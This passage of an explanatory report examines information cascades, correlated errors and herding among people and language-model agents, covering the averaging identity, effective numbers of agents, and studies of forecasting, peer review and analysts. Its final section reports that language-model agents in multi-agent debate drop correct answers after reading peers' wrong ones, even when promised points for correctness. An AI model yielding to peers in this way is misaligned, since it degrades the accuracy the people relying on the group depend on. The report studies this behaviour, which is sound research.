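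The reduction under majority payment makes sense. With five agents whose signals are each right 70 percent of the time, the most accurate group answer is the majority of all five signals, which is right 83.7 percent of the time. An agent paid when the group is right should therefore follow its own signal if it expects the others to do the same. Under individual payment, the same agent would lower its expected pay by contradicting two matching answers.

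However, the signals were free. If agents have to work for their evidence, paying them for a correct majority gives them less reason to do that work. A signal raises a lone agent's chance of being right from 50 to 70 percent. When five agents vote without seeing each other's answers, one agent's signal raises the majority's chance of being right by only 5.3 percentage points, compared with that agent voting at random. So an organiser who paid the same amount for a correct majority as for a correct individual answer would get more honest votes from agents with signals, but fewer agents might bother to get a signal.

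Experiments with longer sequences of decisions fit the basic model less well. In *Self-correcting information cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues set up conditions in which theory predicts severe cascades. Cascades formed, collapsed and formed again. When a new cascade favored the opposite answer from the last one, the switch was usually from the wrong answer to the right one.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when the mistake would do more harm. After two "pass" answers, agent 3 with a "fail" signal believes "pass" is right with probability 0.567, so answering "fail" by mistake would lower its chance of being right by only 13 percentage points. With a "pass" signal, the same mistake would lower that chance by 75 points. An agent that answers "fail" here is therefore more likely to have had a "fail" signal, and the next agent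 can learn something from its answer. Occasional errors thus reveal some information that perfectly rational agents would have suppressed.

### How easily a cascade breaks

Even in the original model, where agents make no mistakes, a little outside evidence can end a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues regard this fragility as an advantage of their theory over explanations based on social pressure or a taste for conformity, under which a bandwagon gets harder to stop as more people join. Once a cascade starts, later answers add no evidence, so a public signal only has to offset what the first few agents knew. In the bill example, a new public "fail" signal that is right just 57 percent of the time is enough to make the next agent follow its own signal again, even if hundreds of agents have already answered "pass".

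Repeated public signals make agents more likely to end up in the right cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate what happens with 1,000 agents whose private signals are right 75 percent of the time. The chance of being in the right cascade at the end is 81 percent with no public signals, 86 percent with an average of one and 98 percent with an average of ten. Once a cascade has started, public information benefits everyone who has yet to answer. But a weak public signal released before the first answer can leave some agents worse off, because it may lead the first agent to ignore its own signal.

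A better-informed agent that answers later can have the same effect. If its signal is right 80 percent of the time and indicates "fail", it will answer "fail" despite the run of "pass" answers. Later agents will then start using their own signals again, but only if they know that this agent is better informed. Otherwise they may take its answer for a mistake and keep copying the earlier ones.

Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a possible real cascade in a New Mexico village, where 84 farmers could switch to a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much. The share who grew it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949 because the villagers thought it tasted worse. This probably wasn't a cascade, since the yield alone was a good reason to try the corn. But it shows how quickly people abandon a popular choice once they have experienced the result. Agents forecasting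 a bill have to answer before they see the result.

Breaking one cascade also does not prevent another. In an experiment by Conlon, Healy and Yoon, participants chose whether to buy or pass, and some could also see ratings. The ratings broke cascades, but a second, third or fourth could then form in the same period. With ratings, there were more cascades, but each was shorter.

A cascade is easy to break only if agents understand how little evidence it contains. An agent that mistakes 100 "pass" answers for 100 separate signals will not change its mind because of a public signal that is right 57 percent of the time. It counts each copied answer as more evidence, so a wrong cascade becomes harder to break as it goes on.

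## What does a group lose when its members' errors are correlated?

In a cascade, later answers add no new information. More often, agents move only part of the way towards the answers they see. How much the group loses then depends on how the organiser combines the answers and how closely the agents' errors matched before they saw each other's answers. If the organiser takes an average, simple arithmetic gives the exact loss.

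### Four guesses

Suppose the truth is 100 and four blind agents guess 80, 90, 110 and 130. Their squared errors are 400, 100, 100 and 900, which average 375. The average guess is 102.5, and its squared error is only 6.25. The difference, 368.75, is the variance of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. This is always so:

squared error of the average = mean individual squared error − variance of the guesses

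*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof that the agents' average squared error equals the squared error of the group's mean plus the agents' average squared difference from that mean. Each agent's error is its difference from the mean plus the mean's difference from the truth. Squaring that sum produces the two squares and a cross term. The differences from the mean add up to zero across the group, so the cross terms cancel. The identity therefore holds on every question, even if the agents are biased or not independent.

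| What the agents do | Final guesses | Mean individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer blind | 80, 90, 110, 130 | 375 | 368.75 | 6.25 |
| Move halfway to the mean | 91.25, 96.25, 106.25, 116.25 | 98.4 | 92.2 | 6.25 |
| All copy the first guess | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| All copy the third guess | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

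When everyone copies the first guess, the mean individual error rises by only 7 percent, but the group's error is 64 times as large. When everyone copies the third guess instead, two agents become more accurate and none becomes less accurate, but the group's error rises from 6.25 to 100. An organiser who looked only at the individual scores would think that showing the answers had helped.

If every agent moves its guess halfway to the group's mean, the average doesn't change. But the guesses now span 25 points instead of 50, which makes them look more certain.

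Disagreement does not in itself make a group's average more accurate. If the first agent had guessed 70 and the fourth 140, the variance and the mean individual error would both have risen by 300, and the average would be no better.

The same identity applies to probabilities, where the squared error is the Brier loss. In the bill example, each blind agent has an expected loss of 0.21, and averaging five agents' probabilities reduces it to 0.183. If four agents copy the first, the expected loss of the average stays at 0.21. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) note in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that a similar decomposition holds for other losses, including the logarithmic one.

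*Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) points out that a group that classifies things can make more errors than its average member. For example, if two of five agents are right on a question, their average error rate is 60 percent, but the majority vote is wrong, so the group's error rate on that question is 100 percent.

### The effective number of agents

The identity describes one question at a time. To predict what more agents would add over many questions, an organiser needs the error correlation, ρ, which measures how far agents are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. If each agent's error averages zero and has variance σ², the average of N agents has an error variance of

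σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The average of n independent agents would have σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

| Error correlation | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | Most that any number is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
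| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ninety extra agents add the equivalent of less than a fifth of one independent agent. An error variance of ρσ² remains however many agents the organiser adds. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this floor in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, using seven language models that responded to 64 trading scenarios. For the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain, the floor was about half of a single model's variance.

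The formula assumes that all agents are equally accurate, every pair's errors are equally correlated, the organiser weights everyone equally, and the agents share no bias. If every agent guesses 10 too high on average, the group will too, however large its effective number is.

It also describes only the simple average, which may not be the best way to combine the answers. In the bill example, the blind agents' forecast errors correlate at 0.84 despite their independent signals, so the formula gives the five agents an effective number of only 1.15. An organiser who combined the five reports properly would have an expected loss of 0.121, against 0.183 for the average. The effective number can therefore be low even when the agents have separate information.

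For majority votes, the formula can indicate a gain when the group actually does worse than one agent. Suppose each agent is right with probability 0.9 on 60 percent of the questions and 0.4 on the rest, or 70 percent of the time overall. Even if the agents never see each other's answers, their errors will have a correlation of 0.29, because they all do badly on the same questions. According to the formula, a very large group is worth 3.5 agents. But its majority is right on the easier 60 percent of the questions and wrong on nearly all the others, so its accuracy is about 60 percent, compared with 70 percent for one agent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general rule for repeated samples from one model. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the most common answer approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the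 model's most likely one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Yet 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The paper attributes the vote's weak result to correlated errors. They probably explain much of the gap, but the vote also counted weaker models as heavily as the best one.

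### What a less correlated agent is worth

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions, drawn from four leading models and one that they had trained for forecasting. The best team used four of the five models. Leaving out Grok 4, which ranked only third by itself, lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50 percent forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers gave no confidence intervals, and they chose and scored the teams on the same questions, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

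Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found diversity less useful. They tested 15 models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried did significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. The two results are compatible because Aitchison's models scored within a few points of each other, so which one was worth adding depended on correlation. The models in the second study differed so much in accuracy that it almost entirely determined which were worth adding.

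### Ten copies of a model in a prediction market

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, trade on questions with one true and one false answer. For each question, the agents traded one at a time in random order for three rounds, and each saw the current price before it traded. An agent bet only if its confidence in an answer exceeded that answer's price, and it spent a larger share of its wealth when the gap was bigger. Each agent started with $100 and carried its balance from one question to the next over 50 questions.

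The agents' errors correlated at 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single agent 70.2 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents all had an effective number between 1.4 and 1.5, and the larger markets were no more accurate.

The agents followed a fixed betting rule and could not learn from their profits, so this does not test whether rewarding individual wealth leads to copying. Wealth gave successful agents more influence on the price but did not act as an incentive.

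Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to direct preference optimization, a training stage that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer raters preferred. Their best evidence comes from Tulu 3, a model family whose developers released a version from each training stage. Preference training raised the error correlation between runs of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. In a second pair of models the correlation rose more, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version was right only 54 percent of the time. An agent that is close to guessing makes scattered errors, so the low starting correlation partly reflects poor accuracy.

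The comparison is good evidence that preference training makes a model's answers more uniform. It is less clear whether that harms a group. A model that gives the same answer every time has an error correlation of one with itself, however accurate it is. The large Tulu model's accuracy rose from 68 to 78 percent with preference training. Less uniform answers can also be less accurate. When the researchers made Llama's sampling much more random, the effective number of agents in a group of ten rose to 3.4, but each agent's accuracy fell from about 70 to 62 percent.

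Using different models lowered the correlation without this problem. Across four model families, separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for runs of different models. Correlations between different models are higher on other tasks. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models that judged how prediction-market questions had turned out.

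### Three models and a human crowd

In the study of 568 Metaculus questions, three models' forecast errors correlated at 0.77, and Spiro puts the effective number of models at about 1.3. The formula above gives 1.18. Both figures apply only to the simple average of the three forecasts.

A stronger reason not to copy these models is that the crowd's forecasts were much more accurate. The Metaculus community had a Brier loss of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, even though the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. If every forecaster had copied the best model, the crowd's loss would have nearly doubled.

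Spiro found no sign that people were copying models. A test of whether the models influenced people's answers on individual questions found no significant effect. Spiro also compared the pattern of errors across five topics. The models overestimated the chance of "yes" most on technology questions, for example. If people had been copying models, their errors should have come to resemble this pattern after the launch of ChatGPT. Instead, the correlation between the two patterns fell from 0.87 before the launch to −0.28 after it. Spiro suggests that the models had learned biases people already held. That is plausible, but with five topics and only 60 questions from after the launch, neither the early resemblance nor its disappearance is statistically significant.

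### Separating observation from shared training

An organiser can separate the effect of seeing peers' answers from that of shared training or sources by running the same agents on the same questions with peers' answers hidden. Any correlation that remains cannot come from observation. The increase in correlation when the answers are visible estimates the effect of observation, whether through copying or reasonable updating.

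The prediction-market study allows a rough version of this comparison. Separate runs of Llama had an error correlation of 0.59. In markets where every agent was trying to find the truth, it was between 0.60 and 0.68. (The 0.70 comes from markets that also contained agents instructed to bet against the truth.) Seeing the price therefore seems to have added less than 0.1 to a correlation that was mostly there already.

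Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of up to thirty copies of one model answer 529 estimation questions blind, then see their teammates' answers and revise twice. The models they tested had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Before any contact, the errors of a typical model's copies already correlated at 0.906 across questions, which makes thirty agents worth about 1.1 independent ones. On each question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the model's usual answer, which was often far from the truth.

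Seeing teammates' answers reduced the spread within five-agent teams by 93 percent. It changed the error that all copies of a model shared by less than 1 percent. When agents revised without seeing any peers, their answers spread further apart, so the convergence came from observation. (A software fault garbled some of the peer answers, but leaving out the affected teams did not change the results for teams of one model.)

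Seeing each other's answers thus made the agents look far more alike, but the group lost almost nothing because its members had little independent information to begin with. The result may not hold for the strongest models, which the study did not include, or for agents that each have their own evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that people's estimates also converge under social influence without becoming more accurate, but people usually start with more varied errors.

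### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

An organiser who can't rerun the agents has to look for copying in their answers. Examiners do this with students' answers, using answer-copying indices. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) describes the usual method. For each question, the examiner estimates how likely two students are to give the same answer if neither copies. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of matches, and the examiner checks whether the actual number is too high to be chance.

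Shared wrong answers are better evidence of copying than shared right answers, as they are with websites that copy each other's data. Suppose two students each get 80 percent of a four-option test right and choose at random among the wrong options when they err. If the first student has the right answer, the second will match it 80 percent of the time without copying and 100 percent of the time with copying, so copying makes a match only 1.25 times as likely. If the first student has a wrong answer, the second will match it only 6.7 percent of the time without copying, so copying makes a match 15 times as likely.

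The K-index, which the American testing organisation ETS has used, is based only on wrong answers. Holland (1996), in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, found that it usually gives a cautious estimate of the probability of chance agreement. Lewis and Thayer (1998), in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, point out that the index therefore cannot detect copying from a student with no wrong answers, and it detects little if the student has only a few.

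*Catching Cheating Students* (Levitt and Lin, 2015) examined a science course at a leading university and also found that matching wrong answers were a stronger sign of cheating than matching right answers. According to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the average pair of students shared 2.34 wrong answers, and pairs who sat together shared 1.1 more. When the university assigned seats at random and increased monitoring, the evidence of cheating almost vanished. Levitt and Lin conclude that students choosing to sit with their study partners cannot explain the matches.

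These indices mislead when agents are alike in ways the indices don't account for. Romero and colleagues warn that students with very similar educations tend to give similar answers, and that an index can fail if it assumes the wrong probabilities. Language models are an extreme case. In the Colombian law study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models had missed, and found that on some of them every model had chosen the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. An examiner would take that as proof of copying, but neither model had seen the other's answers during the test.

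Suppose that two similar models are each right 80 percent of the time, but when one is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time without seeing it. Copying then makes a shared wrong answer only 1.4 times as likely, compared with the figure of 15 times that an examiner might use for students. If each question counts as separate evidence, ten shared wrong answers multiply the odds of copying by about 27, but using the student figure would multiply them by more than 500 billion.

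The organiser can estimate the expected number of matches by running the same models without letting them see each other's answers. Another test, suggested by random seating, is to randomly assign which peers each agent sees, then check whether agents share more wrong answers with those peers than with equally similar peers they did not see.

### When convergence costs nothing

Convergence does no harm if the answer everyone copies is at least as accurate as the aggregate it replaces. In the four-guess example, the blind average misses the truth by 2.5, so the group does at least as well by copying any answer between 97.5 and 102.5. None of the four original guesses falls in that range, although two of them are more accurate than the typical guess. Agents can therefore copy someone more accurate than themselves and still make the group less accurate.

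Correlated errors also do no harm if only individual accuracy matters, as when someone consults a single agent or each agent acts on its own answer. In the four-guess example, copying the guess of 110 cuts the expected squared error of an individual answer from 375 to 100.

In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, language models made prices more accurate when their shared information was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When the models could see a reasonably accurate estimate of an asset's value, prices stayed closer to the true value as models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only models trading, prices ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as with only random traders. The false information came from the researchers rather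 than from other agents' answers, but a wrong answer that everyone copies would produce the same kind of shared error.

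## How strongly do people herd when they see others' answers?

People usually start with more varied errors than copies of one language model do, so they can lose more independent information when they see each other's answers. Experimenters have mostly measured that loss with factual questions, where they can pay each person for accuracy and compare the group's answer with the truth. People's answers nearly always converge in these experiments, but the group's answer does not always get worse.

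### Twelve people, five guesses each

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 students in Zurich estimate six Swiss statistics, including the country's population density, the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, in separate cubicles, and answered each question five times before learning the right answer. Each of the five estimates earned 1.40 Swiss francs if it was within 10 percent of the truth, 0.70 if within 20 percent and 0.35 if within 40 percent. Students were paid only for their own accuracy, not for agreeing with the others or beating them.

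The members of each group answered two questions without seeing anyone else's estimates. On two more, they saw the average of the twelve estimates from the previous round. On the last two, they saw a chart of all the estimates from every earlier round.

Most first guesses were too low, and a few were far too high. The true population density is 184 people per square kilometre, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 2,644. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which was 132. It averages the logarithms of the guesses, so the huge ones have less weight.

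The spread of the group's guesses shrank sharply when students could see the others' estimates, but hardly changed when they couldn't. The error of the group's geometric mean fell slightly, though the drop was statistically significant in only some of the tests.

When group members saw each other's estimates, the truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. On a scale from 6 (the truth lies between the two middle guesses) to 0 (it lies outside the range), these groups scored about one point lower. Their members nevertheless became more confident in their answers than students who saw no estimates.

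The four-guess example shows how a group's range can stop including the truth in this way. Suppose the truth is 120 instead of 100. The blind guesses of 80, 90, 110 and 130 enclose it, but if everyone moves halfway to the mean, the guesses run only from 91.25 to 116.25. The mean individual squared error falls from 675 to 398, so the agents score better on average, but an organiser who uses the range as a guide to uncertainty would rule out the right answer.

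### Did the groups get worse?

The group's squared error equals the mean individual squared error minus the variance of the members' answers, so if the variance falls and the group's error does not rise, the members must have become more accurate on average. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, reanalysed the Zurich data and found that members did become more accurate on average. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) replied that individuals can benefit while the group develops "a collective tunnel vision".

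Both sides can be right, because they disagree mainly about what counts as harm. The crowd's advantage over its members shrank only because the members became more accurate, which doesn't harm an organiser who only wants the aggregate. But the narrower range of answers and the unjustified confidence do harm anyone who has to decide how far to trust that aggregate.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the aggregate improved. Becker (2018) argues in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that it had too little statistical power to detect an improvement. Lorenz and colleagues think the small gain they saw came from their choice of questions. On all six, the geometric mean of the first guesses was too low and the ordinary average, which some students saw, was too high. A student who moved a little towards the displayed number therefore tended to move towards the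 truth. On other questions, the same display might have moved the group away from the truth.

*Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) tested whether individual pay contributes to the convergence by varying whether participants could see each other's responses and whether they were paid for their own accuracy or the group's. Participants paid for their own accuracy moved towards the group mean, and the group did worse. When participants were paid for the group's performance, opinions became more diverse and the group did better. Hung and Plott likewise saw fewer cascades when they paid everyone for a correct majority.

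### Why a group's average can improve

Becker's dissertation also describes an experiment that Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) published as *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as guessing the number of candies in a jar or the calories in a plate of food, and paid them for the accuracy of their final estimates. Participants first answered without seeing anyone else's estimate, then revised twice, each time after seeing the average estimate of the peers they were connected to.

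The researchers placed these participants in networks of 40. In a decentralised network, everyone had the same number of connections, while in a centralised one, a randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. Control groups revised their estimates twice without seeing anyone else's.

In the decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the estimates (a measure of their spread) fell by 43 percent, and the average individual error by 23 percent. The error of the group's answer also fell, by 10 percent for the mean and 12 percent for the median. In the control groups, the spread and the average individual error each fell by only 3 percent, and the group's answer did not detectably change, so the chance to revise an answer does not by itself explain the improvement.

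To explain it, the researchers used a model in which each revision is a weighted average:

new estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average of the visible estimates

If everyone is equally visible and gives their own estimate the same weight a, the group's mean doesn't change. In the experiment, however, people whose first estimates were more accurate revised less. The correlation between a person's initial error and the size of their revision was 0.41, partly because someone far from the truth is usually also far from the others and has further to move. After the researchers controlled for that distance, the correlation was still 0.25.

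The four guesses show what difference this makes. The true value is again 100. In every row but the last, "halfway" means halfway to the original group mean of 102.5.

| Who moves | Final guesses | Average | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80, 90, 110, 130 | 102.5 | 6.25 |
| Everyone moves halfway | 91.25, 96.25, 106.25, 116.25 | 102.5 | 6.25 |
| Only the two least accurate move halfway | 91.25, 90, 110, 116.25 | 101.9 | 3.5 |
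| Only the two most accurate move halfway | 80, 96.25, 106.25, 130 | 103.1 | 9.8 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the first agent's guess | 80, 85, 95, 105 | 91.25 | 76.6 |

The results for the decentralised networks resembled the third row. The more firmly a group's accurate members held on to their estimates, the more its mean improved, with a correlation of 0.71 across 59 group estimates. This mechanism depends on people having some idea of when they are more accurate than others. On a question where the most stubborn people are the most mistaken, the same mechanism would make the average worse, as in the fourth row.

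*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* suggests that an organiser could use such differences by accounting for how strongly each person resists the others' estimates. The organiser would need each person's answers from before and after seeing the others', since resistance can't be measured from a single answer.

The centralised networks converged just as much, but whether the group's answer improved or got worse depended on the central person's first guess. The error of the group's mean fell by 43 percent when that guess was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose when it was on the other side. An inaccurate guess could still help. For example, if the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central guess of 120 pulls the group in the right direction.

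Decentralised networks are not always better, though. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. The question about Swiss population density may show why. If the members of a decentralised group all weighted their own guesses equally, the group would converge near the average of 2,644. A group that followed one typical member would end up much closer to the true figure of 184, since the median first guess was 130.

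### Answering in turn

In the Zurich and network experiments, everyone gave a first estimate before seeing anyone else's. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, skipped this step and had participants say one after another which of two answers they thought was correct. The European University Institute's summary of the study, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, reports that individual votes became more accurate on average, but majorities were more often wrong.

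In Frey and van de Rijt's first four sessions, each with 25 questions in the comparison, the majority was right on 91 of 100 questions when people voted independently and on 78 when they could see earlier votes. The majority was right more often under independent voting in every session except one, which was a tie.

The cascade model predicts the same pattern. When the five agents in the bill example vote in turn instead of voting blind, the average agent's accuracy rises from 70 to 72.7 percent, while the majority's accuracy falls from 83.7 to 75.1 percent.

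Frey and van de Rijt note that earlier experiments found the opposite when people voted independently and could then revise their votes. Revising does not help the majority in the bill example, where every signal is equally good. But if better-informed voters are less likely to switch, a correct minority can persuade others, much as accurate members improved the average in the decentralised networks.

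In a second experiment, run online, 100 people answered each question one after another. On easy questions, later participants eventually corrected early mistakes. On difficult ones, if the first few people were wrong, the majority was still wrong after 100 answers. This is probably because many people know the answer to an easy question and will contradict any majority, whereas almost everyone has only weak evidence about a difficult one. Having people answer in turn therefore does the most damage on difficult questions, where a group would be most useful.

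The effect also depends on the type of answer. In the simulations in *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting*, seeing others' opinions improved majority votes. The four guesses show one way this can happen. Suppose the truth is 100 and the agents vote on whether the number is above 95. Their blind guesses split the vote two to two. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the second agent's guess rises from 90 to 96.25 and the right answer wins three to one, although the average stays the same. But if they voted on whether the number is above 101 and converged fully on their mean of 102.5, all four would wrongly vote yes.

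These differences in design explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. A blind first answer records each person's own evidence, and making all answers equally visible stops one person's error from spreading to the whole group. People can then adjust their estimates slightly, giving a peer's opinion some weight without discarding their own. When people take turns choosing between two answers, even a little influence can keep their own evidence from showing in their choices at all.

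### Professional forecasters

Stock analysts publish their forecasts of companies' earnings, so each can see the consensus, which is the average of the others' forecasts. Many forecasts are close to the consensus, but this alone does not show herding, because analysts also react to the same news. If a company announces that it has lost its largest customer, every analyst will cut their forecast.

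Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test for herding that allows for analysts seeing the same news. Suppose the consensus forecast is $1.00 per share, and an analyst thinks earnings are as likely to be above $1.10 as below it. If she forecasts $1.10, earnings will beat her forecast half the time. They will beat it more often if she moves towards the consensus and forecasts $1.05, and less often if she exaggerates and forecasts $1.15.

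The test therefore measures how often forecasts above the consensus turn out higher than actual earnings, and how often forecasts below it turn out lower. If forecasts are honest, both rates should be one half. News that every analyst has seen moves both the forecast and the consensus, so it does not change these rates. An unexpected boom in the industry lowers the first rate and raises the second, so averaging the two largely cancels its effect.

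Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts do the opposite of herding, making forecasts that differ from the consensus by more than their own information justifies. Even a forecast close to the consensus can be exaggerated in this way. For example, if the consensus is slightly below $1.01, an analyst who believes $1.01 might report $1.02.

However, the test can only show whether analysts misreport their beliefs, and an analyst who reports her belief honestly may still have copied it from others. If she gives up her own research and submits exactly the consensus, her forecast is neither above nor below it, so the test does not count it. The finding is good evidence that analysts don't timidly move their forecasts towards the consensus, but it doesn't show that they collect as much information as they would if they couldn't see each other's forecasts.

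Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found evidence of herding in analysts' recommendations to buy or sell a stock. Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer. Jegadeesh and Kim conclude that investors know analysts tend to herd and so take departures from the consensus more seriously. This evidence is indirect, because recommendations that move away from the consensus may simply contain more news.

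Analysts also differ in how much they herd. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified earnings forecasts as bold or herding. Analysts with more experience and a better record were more likely to be bold, which fits the finding that accurate people revise less. Analysts at larger brokerages were also more likely to be bold, whereas Jegadeesh and Kim, who studied recommendations, found that they were more likely to herd. Perhaps the results differ because earnings forecasts can soon be checked against actual earnings, while recommendations are harder to prove wrong.

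Neither result isolates the effect of individual scoring, because analysts also want to protect their reputations and beat their rivals. An experiment on the earnings-forecasting site Estimize tested the effect of seeing others' forecasts more directly, by hiding the consensus from some forecasters.

### Weak signs of herding on Metaculus and in peer review

Critics of Metaculus have complained that its points system rewards lazy users for repeating the median forecast, which they can see. One user looked for signs of this in 626 resolved yes/no questions. If many later forecasters copied the median, the range containing the middle half of the forecasts on a question should narrow as more people joined, but its average width barely changed, from 21.1 percentage points after 8 forecasters to 20.9 after 32.

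That is fairly good evidence that later forecasters did not copy the exact median on a large scale. If half of those who joined after the eighth forecaster had copied it, 12 of the first 32 forecasts would have been at the median, and the span would have shrunk to about 8 points. Moderate influence is harder to rule out, because the analysis had only group-level data. It also could not detect herding that was equally strong among the first few forecasters and later ones. Another user who looked at the data found that people chose the exact median unusually often, even after accounting for their preference for multiples of five.

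In the same analysis, Brier loss was 0.012 lower for each doubling in the number of forecasters, which suggests that later forecasters added some information. But the 95 percent confidence interval ranged from a decrease of 0.026 to an increase of 0.002, and questions that attract more people may be easier.

In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the first reviewer to speak in a discussion sways the others. They used 1,544 papers that had divided reviewers at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers had already scored each paper from 1 to 6 without seeing the other reviews. For about half the papers, the researchers asked the most favorable reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the least favorable one to join. For the rest, they reversed the order.

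The requests worked well enough for a fair test, since the reviewers who opened the discussion had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21 percent of the papers in the first group and 25 percent in the second, whereas herding would produce a difference in the opposite direction. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval includes an advantage of at most about one percentage point from a favorable opening.

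The reviewers still converged. The standard deviation of the scores on each paper fell by about a fifth in both groups, while the mean score hardly changed. So the trial is evidence against a special influence of the first speaker, but not against herding in general. The reviewers learned little from the first message because they had already formed their own opinions and could read everyone else's when the discussion opened. Also, nobody scored them on accuracy, because there was no agreed right answer.

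Some older experiments found that the first proposal in a discussion predicted the group's decision better than the average of its members' initial opinions. But the first speakers in those experiments had volunteered, and may have been the most assertive members. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Weisband in which first speakers chosen at random had much less influence than those who volunteered.

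They also cite a study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of hospital care. Discussion made the two reviewers in a pair agree more with each other, but it didn't increase their agreement with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had helped them find the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too.

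## Do language-model agents copy peers when scored on correctness?

Experimenters can pay people for accurate answers, and they can tell a language model in its prompt that it will earn a point for each right answer. In the most direct test of this incentive, the promise did not seem to stop models from giving up right answers after reading their peers' wrong ones.

The test used a procedure called multi-agent debate. Several models, or several copies of one model, first answer a question blind and explain their reasoning. Each then reads the others' answers and explanations and submits a revised answer. After one or more rounds of revision, a majority vote decides the group's answer. Because the first answers are blind, researchers can count harmful flips (changes from correct to wrong after seeing peers' answers) and corrections (changes from wrong to correct). They can also compare the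 final vote with a vote on the blind answers.

### Promising a payoff for correct answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among agents using three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. They formed ten groups of three agents, some with three copies of one model and others with a mix of models. The agents answered questions from tests of common sense (CommonSenseQA), academic knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), then had two rounds to revise their answers.

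With an ordinary prompt, debate lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. All ten groups got worse on the common-sense test, seven on MMLU and four on mathematics. The changes ranged from a loss of 12.0 percentage points to a gain of 5.6. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since most accuracy figures had standard errors of one to four points. Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one when no other agent agreed with them.

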